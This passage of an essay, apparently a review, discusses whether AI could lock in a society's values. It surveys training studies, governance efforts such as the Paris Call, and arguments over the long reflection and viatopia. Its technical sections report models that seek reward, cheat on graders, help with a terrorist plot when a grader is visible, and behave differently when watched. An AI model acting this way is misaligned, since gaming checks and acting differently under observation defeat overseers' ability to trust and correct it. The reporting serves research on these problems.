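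Further training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. Training on conversations in which an AI carefully advised a user facing an ethical dilemma achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth of the data, although the AI in them never had to act itself. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

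So values learned in one kind of situation can affect behaviour in another, especially when the training includes reasons. But the step from giving advice to taking action is small compared with the changes a society might go through in a thousand years. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out that Claude would do harm in other situations. They also found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and that it answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about its own. The model's values evidently depended partly on its playing a character, which it could stop doing.

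Founders would also want to choose which values carried over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about their intended values before learning from examples of behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes two identical models that learned the same preferences about cheese. One had first read documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and it went on to take more pro-American positions on policy. The other had read that the preferences were about affordability, and it came to prefer accessible art and fashion. This gives modest support to Forethought's claim that AI could preserve a wide variety of values. However, Li and colleagues did not test whether the values would survive reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well over many attempts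 at a task.

Training can also improve a model's test results without improving its behaviour much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on dilemmas like those in their test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Developers use tests to find out which kinds of training carry over to other situations, but an institution meant to last for centuries could not test its model on situations in the distant future.

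### Models that follow the grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, usually an automated program, to score the model's attempts. A model might learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. Both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which a grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

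The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The late version was also more likely to adopt whatever programming style it believed the grader favored, while its choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed much less.

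These versions of o3 had no safety training, and most of the tests involved programming, so the percentages do not describe the AI systems that people use. The experiment is more informative about a possible weakness in an AI-enforced constitution. If a system obeyed the constitution only because it expected a grader to reward obedience, anyone who took control of the grader could change the system's behavior without editing the constitution.

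The effect does not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3 as a course project and did not find it. The effect can also be limited to tasks that appear to be graded. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks it could find. The model cheated freely when something was scoring its work, but it was no worse than the ordinary version when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It became willing to help with such plots once the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

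Newer models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies did so more than 10% of the time. Over 100 independent opportunities, even a model with a rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and one with a rate of 4.1% has a 98% chance. A single act of cheating would rarely bring down an institution, but copies of the same model would tend to cheat in the same places, so a majority vote among them would not correct it.

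Good values may also become harder to remove. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and concern for human wellbeing to OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Hostile prompts had much less effect on it than on an ordinary model, and later training on harmful examples eroded its traits less. A permanent institution would need far stronger resistance of this kind, since its opponents could keep trying for centuries. Such resistance would also make mistaken values harder to correct. OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid that by including willingness to accept correction among the traits, but this lets whoever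 does the correcting change the values.

### Selection inside a training run

Training resembles competition between value systems because it makes some behaviours more common at the expense of others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes.

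The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, conveys the basic idea. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a small artificial problem in which the researchers could list every possible answer and calculate the result exactly. If each answer has a fixed trait score *s*, and *ω* is the factor by which one step of training changes that answer's frequency, then the average level of the trait changes by

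Cov(ω, s)

A trait therefore spreads if the answers that have it tend to be the ones that training makes more frequent.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are written to please the grader and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest earn 0.6. If each round of training changes the frequency of answers in proportion to their reward, the share written to please the grader rises to 12.9% after one round and passes 99% after 24. A trait that earns no reward itself can spread too. If 60% of the grader-pleasing answers are also boastful, compared with 20% of the others, the share of all answers that are boastful rises from 24% to about 60%.

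If both kinds of answer earned the same reward, the covariance would be zero and their shares would not change. A perfect grader would remove the pressure towards grader-pleasing but not the grader-pleasing already present. A model's dispositions before reinforcement learning therefore matter, which may be why documents about values help. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning tasks were designed to make the model harmless, so both stages of training pushed in the same direction.

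*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers evidence from a much larger system. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped to predict its behaviour afterwards, but the frequency of some habits could change dramatically. Predictions improved when the developers combined a habit's initial frequency with how much the reward favoured it, and they used these predictions to suppress unwanted habits such as unnecessary formatting. Developers may therefore be able to foresee and prevent some changes, although a subtle change in a model's idea of justice is much harder to recognise than a change in formatting.

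Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simpler mathematical model, proposes a similar link between variety and reward-seeking. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that varied safety training helps good behaviour carry over to new situations. Varied training may do both, in which case an institution could not make its AI more adaptable without also strengthening the pressure towards reward-seeking.

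None of these studies followed a model's values through a long series of successors. An institution that replaced its governing model every six months would make 200 replacements in a century. To have a 90% chance of keeping its values throughout, it would need the risk of failure at each replacement to be no more than about 1 in 1,900. Present methods cannot measure so small a risk, let alone guarantee it. The findings of 2026 show that developers can influence an AI's values in lasting ways during one model's training, which is a necessary but very early step towards making them permanent.

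### A race that its leaders say they want to slow

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies leading the AI race, advocated a coordinated slowdown after their models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Sam (2026) points out in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that this would require a kind of collusion that is normally improper between competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay on pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his December 2026 newsletter *AI #197* that the essay sets out what legislation should include and what Anthropic has already done on its own.

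To help monitor the pace of AI development, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and asked other companies to do the same, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Rivals who agreed to advance in step would need some shared measure like this. But base-model perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, so a company could keep it level while making its finished models much more capable.

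Meanwhile, AI companies are still competing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in the same month that it proposed the measure. We would expect this both from companies that would accept a joint slowdown but lose by slowing alone and from companies that mainly want their competitors to slow down. We cannot tell from their public statements which kind they are.

Verification is proving difficult even between parties that have chosen to cooperate. OpenAI invited four outside organisations to examine its safety work from inside the company. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, one of the four, accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which covered the company's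 largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused. The disagreement may be an ordinary problem of a pilot project, but an American company and a Chinese one would have much less reason to trust each other with the same information.

A government could make the companies under its authority slow down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is considering a special legislative session on AI, and *Open Thread 462* reports that his recommendations mention a cap on the speed of automated AI research only as a possible future action. Such a cap would not bind China. Mowshowitz expects AI to keep producing dangerous surprises, and thinks some could be terrifying if American companies did not have a large lead. Anyone who sees the lead as a source of safety has a reason to oppose any agreement that might shrink it.

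The United States and China also compete over the chips that AI needs, and American export controls are meant to limit China's supply. Chips are among the easier things to count in an AI treaty because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, but checking what a rival does with them would be harder.

### The Paris Call

The broadest recent agreement between governments and AI companies is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, accept responsibility for their part in the AI industry, and share information and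 early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to BetaKit, nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce their commitments. The French government's announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister supported closer cooperation on assessing risks and also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

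Even full compliance would not end the race, because the Call does not limit how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. Compliance could still help with a later agreement. Rivals cannot keep a binding deal unless they can detect violations, and common tests and incident reports would provide some of the information they need. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, which shows that direct competitors can accept the same disclosure rules, at least when the rules are undemanding.

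The G20, which includes the two leading powers, the United States and China, may take up the subject next. Libnanews reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of the group's discussions when Britain presides over it in 2027, and that his government wants to advance international standards. But the G20 cannot oblige either power to accept a standard, and common standards could still leave both free to keep racing.

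### How much authority governments give AI

An AI-enforced constitution would also require governments to give AI systems far more authority than these systems have had so far. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said decisions on government contracts would move to it step by step. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the system, so legal authority stayed with an elected politician.

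Wisconsin's Supreme Court also set limits in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a commercial program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not to use that estimate to decide whether the defendant went to prison or for how long.

An AI system can have more influence over decisions than its formal role suggests. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag childcare benefit applications that seemed likely to contain fraud or errors. An official then reviewed each flagged case, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no explanation of the model's score. It is hard to overrule a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. The wider scandal over false accusations of fraud brought down the Dutch government in 2021, which shows that voters and parliament could still hold the government to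 account.

In all three cases people kept the power to switch the system off, and none of the systems commanded police or soldiers. People now openly debate whether governments should ever go further. Mowshowitz reports that many people reject handing the future over to AI, but also that many now expect strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists. Rivalry could be part of that pressure, since a government that kept slower human officials in charge might fear losing to one that did not. Competing states might then give AI systems decisive authority well before anyone could show that the systems' values would last.

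## Moral arguments about whether to settle values

A government that could give an AI system lasting authority over its values would still have to decide whether it should. The answer may vary by value, since a society could permanently ban slavery and still leave its tax system open to change.

### The case for a settlement

People who have won protection from slavery or torture have good reason to prevent later rulers from removing it. If such a right stays open to revision, it could be lost to pressures unrelated to whether it is justified. MacAskill, in passages quoted in Hanson's Overcoming Bias review of *What We Owe the Future*, points out that faster growth or higher fertility does not make a society morally superior. He warns that, without any restraint, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power would eventually suppress all others.

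A settlement could also save the wealth and lives that rivals waste on arms races, and it could prevent someone with worse values from making theirs permanent first. But almost every faction thinks its rivals' values are worse than its own, so the argument for moving first gives all of them a reason to hurry. Hanson suspects that many people who want to limit competition are confident they know the best values and fear those values would lose.

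Some important protections do not require a complete end-state. A short list of prohibitions could protect basic rights, a treaty could limit weapons, and safeguards against coups could stop anyone from seizing permanent power, all without society settling what a good life is.

### Errors that nobody could repair

Intelligent people have been confident about terrible moral views. In an interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who thought seriously about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that we might take factory farming.

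In each of these examples, a society failed to protect someone, so the examples are a stronger reason against permanently settling who deserves protection than against permanently banning torture. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, and expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights so that the companies can keep owning them. A constitution written today might therefore exclude most of the beings it would govern. But giving every digital being a vote could also be a mistake, because digital beings could multiply until they held nearly all the votes.

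Even well-meaning theories can disagree completely about the best future. Totalism measures the value of a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories first subtract a threshold from each person's welfare. Suppose the threshold is 1, and a society must choose between a trillion minds with a welfare of 0.5 each and a billion minds with a welfare of 100 each:

| | Trillion minds | Billion minds |
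|---|---|---|
| Totalism | +500 billion | +100 billion |
| Critical-level theory | −500 billion | +99 billion |

Under totalism, the larger population is five times as good, while under the critical-level theory it is worse than no population at all. A society that permanently adopted the wrong theory could lose most of what it might have achieved, or do enormous harm.

Delay seems to sacrifice little by comparison. MacAskill notes that the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, and 10,000 years of thought would take 0.001% of that time. But the society would have to survive that long. If its yearly risk of destruction were 1 in 10,000, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, compared with 99% if the risk were 1 in a million.

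Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubts that keeping options open helps as much as its supporters think. He thinks that if careful, compassionate people end up in charge, they will probably avoid most bad outcomes anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from irreversible accidents, after which such people would have no say.

### Too much control or too little

Carlsmith warns that too little control could let dangerous weapons or growth-only values spread until nobody could stop them, while too much could make the authority that prevents this totalitarian, or merely incompetent, stagnant and closed to newcomers. He compares stopping rival values from arising to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

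He also warns that people who call for central control tend to imagine the version they favour and may get a much worse one. Unrestrained competition might also be less bleak than it sounds. Beings devoted to expansion would still need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they would be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious. Carlsmith still thinks such a world could plausibly be so bad that we should not simply let it happen.

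Hanson worries more about central control. He says values could stop changing either because one power imposed them everywhere or because long competition selected the fittest. He guesses that values would converge much faster if a central body regulated competition. A body created to stop competition from settling values might therefore settle them sooner than competition would have.

How serious this is depends on what the body may do. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord favours only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. An agency that inspects AI chips has far less influence over culture than one that licenses religions. But the body would need great force to enforce even a narrow rule on a superpower that did not consent, and that force would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

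### The long reflection

Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then spend a long time working out what it wants, a period he calls the long reflection, and only afterwards take bold steps that it could not undo.

During the reflection, the safeguards against catastrophe and the delay on radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, would be fixed. Ethics, politics and most technology would stay open. Nobody would be in charge. In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord describes the reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality. He is wary of a formal structure because it might trap people in a mistake. In MacAskill's early version, AIs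 would supply arguments, but people would make the final judgements or hand them over to the AIs only gradually.

Hanson attacks the idea of a long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government. He also argues that people would grow used to a static world of debate and come to think it ideal, and that a small group could prolong the reflection forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

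Whether the reflection ends depends heavily on the voting rule. If 100 delegations each have an independent 95% chance of agreeing to end it, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. It is practically certain that at least 75 will agree. But a lower threshold also makes it easier to stop too soon, which Dai fears people might do out of overconfidence.

Ord replies that he and MacAskill have not proposed halting all change, and that Hanson is attacking a straw man. In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, another defender suggests forbidding only changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answers that with enough effort and coordination, people might reverse almost anything short of extinction.

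Ord answers the charge that all of life would have to stop, but someone must still decide which changes are radical. AI companions, for example, might transform a culture over fifty years without any single step seeming to need approval. An authority able to prevent this would resemble the one Hanson fears, but without one, values could drift far before anyone finished reflecting.

Dai thinks people need more than time, because they are bad at philosophy, unaware of how bad they are, easy to manipulate and strongly driven by status. Ord largely agrees about these flaws but takes hope from three thousand years of moral progress, even though very few people were free to think about such questions for much of that time. Ord wants to deal with urgent dangers first, while Dai thinks humanity can be secure only after it has largely corrected itself. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports a related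 objection, that reaching security may require some of the decisions people wanted to postpone.

AI might shorten the process. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, AI-assisted thought could eventually achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. But Ord wants the reflection to come before superintelligence, with the help of narrower and safer tools. Building superintelligence to help with the reflection would mean taking one of the steps he wants to delay.

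### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, viatopia, of which the long reflection would be one kind. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines it as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Just as a teenager who hasn't chosen a career can still get a good education, a society that doesn't know its destination can still acquire things that would help it reach almost any good one. His list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war.

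MacAskill rejects aiming for an ideal end-state, because past utopias now look dystopian. He also thinks solving problems one at a time is inadequate when superintelligence may bring many at once. His alternative, viatopia, would fix only the structures that keep many futures possible and help better arguments win, leaving the end-state open. MacAskill wants these structures to be hard to overturn but has not yet specified who could amend them.

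The definition makes a viatopia hard to recognise, because nobody can be sure a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of what that future is. The list of useful resources only partly solves this problem. Wealth and technology would also help a tyrant, so much depends on the institutions that control these resources.

### Laws that expire

Explicitly temporary commitments fix a rule for a set period, then let whoever the agreement names, such as a future parliament or the parties to a treaty, decide whether to renew it. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The members of Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. According to MacAskill, the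 temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

He recommends such terms for questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, including AI rights and the ownership of space. A law could also expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years. If AI systems thought a thousand times faster than people, they would do 19,000 years' worth of thinking in 19 calendar years.

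Short commitments might grow into longer ones. MacAskill imagines the leading country pausing AI development for one month and then extending the pause if its leaders need more time. A global convention might also adopt a constitution for one year while it negotiates the next. Watts objected that extending commitments from a month to a year and then longer could gradually lead to lock-in. The sequence does resemble lock-in escape velocity, but it differs if the people bound by the rules can in practice refuse to renew them. They might lose that power if the temporary government controlled the police and army.

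Expiry is also a poor way to protect basic rights. Under Jefferson's rule, a ban on slavery would need a new vote every 19 years, and its opponents could end it by winning any one of those votes.

### What an open society must lock in

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes institutions that only permitted processes, such as voting or further reflection, can change. These institutions fix the procedure but let the voters or deliberators whom the founders have named decide policy. A fixed procedure is compatible with open policy, just as the fixed rules of chess do not determine who wins.

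Political procedures influence results. A constitution that permanently denied digital beings a vote would leave their status to others forever. If a majority could amend the voting rules, it could include them, but it could also exclude its opponents. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox": a society must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

A simple calculation shows what has to be locked in. Suppose a society reviews its values every 19 years. Each review has a 10% chance of correcting mistaken values and a 1% chance of abandoning correct ones. In the long run, the society has correct values

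0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

of the time, wherever it started. If the founders had a 60% chance of being right and made their values permanent, the chance would stay at 60%. Revision is therefore better in this example, but only because reviews correct more than they corrupt. If both chances were 1%, the long-run figure would be 50%, and the permanent settlement would be better. Dai's list of human flaws is a reason to doubt that reviews would go as well as in the first case.

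If each review also carried a 0.1% chance that the winners would abolish all later reviews, the process would have only a 59% chance of still being open after 10,000 years and 526 reviews. Raising that to 90% would require reducing the risk to about 1 in 5,000 per review. An open society can survive many bad decisions as long as it can revisit them, so the rule it most needs to entrench is that no winner may cancel the next review.

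The middle positions are therefore coherent, but someone or something must still enforce the permanent part. If officials enforce it, they may abuse their power. If an AI system does, people must be able to correct its mistakes without being able to seize control of it. No proposal yet explains how to guarantee both.

### "Deep Utopia"

If all this went well, people might have nothing left to do. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "solved world", in which AI does everything better than people can. The book distinguishes shallow redundancy, when nobody needs a job, from deep redundancy, when effort of any kind is pointless (see Hammerton's 2024 review). For example, nanobots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and brain editing could give them skills without study.

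Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder to address, but he suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for some loss of meaning, and that AI could design challenges to provide "artificial purpose". Some purposes also depend on who acts. The Independent gives the example of a handmade gift for a loved one, which a machine could not replace.

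Some philosophers, such as Thaddeus Metz, think a meaningful life must produce something good, which people whose efforts are no longer needed could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would compensate for a loss of meaning. Without such an account, we cannot tell whether the solved world would be better than a harder one.

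In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson objects that Bostrom's book reflects the values of academics in rich Western countries and contains little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. He expects the inhabitants of any such future to have very different values. A settlement designed to satisfy people like Bostrom might therefore be unsuitable for many people alive today and for those who would have to live in it.

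The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that the world would stay solved. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he points out that technology cannot give everyone first place or control over everyone else. If even one lineage of AIs kept multiplying, others would have to compete with it for finite resources. He thinks futures without such competition would be unstable, though the competition might be cooperative and even beautiful. Competition would also give people something difficult and important to do, so a settlement that ended it might remove one cure for the boredom of Nietzsche's last man.

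The long reflection would also leave people with one important task. In MacAskill's early version, they keep the final say on moral questions even when AIs reason better. They would lose that task if they ever settled their values for good.
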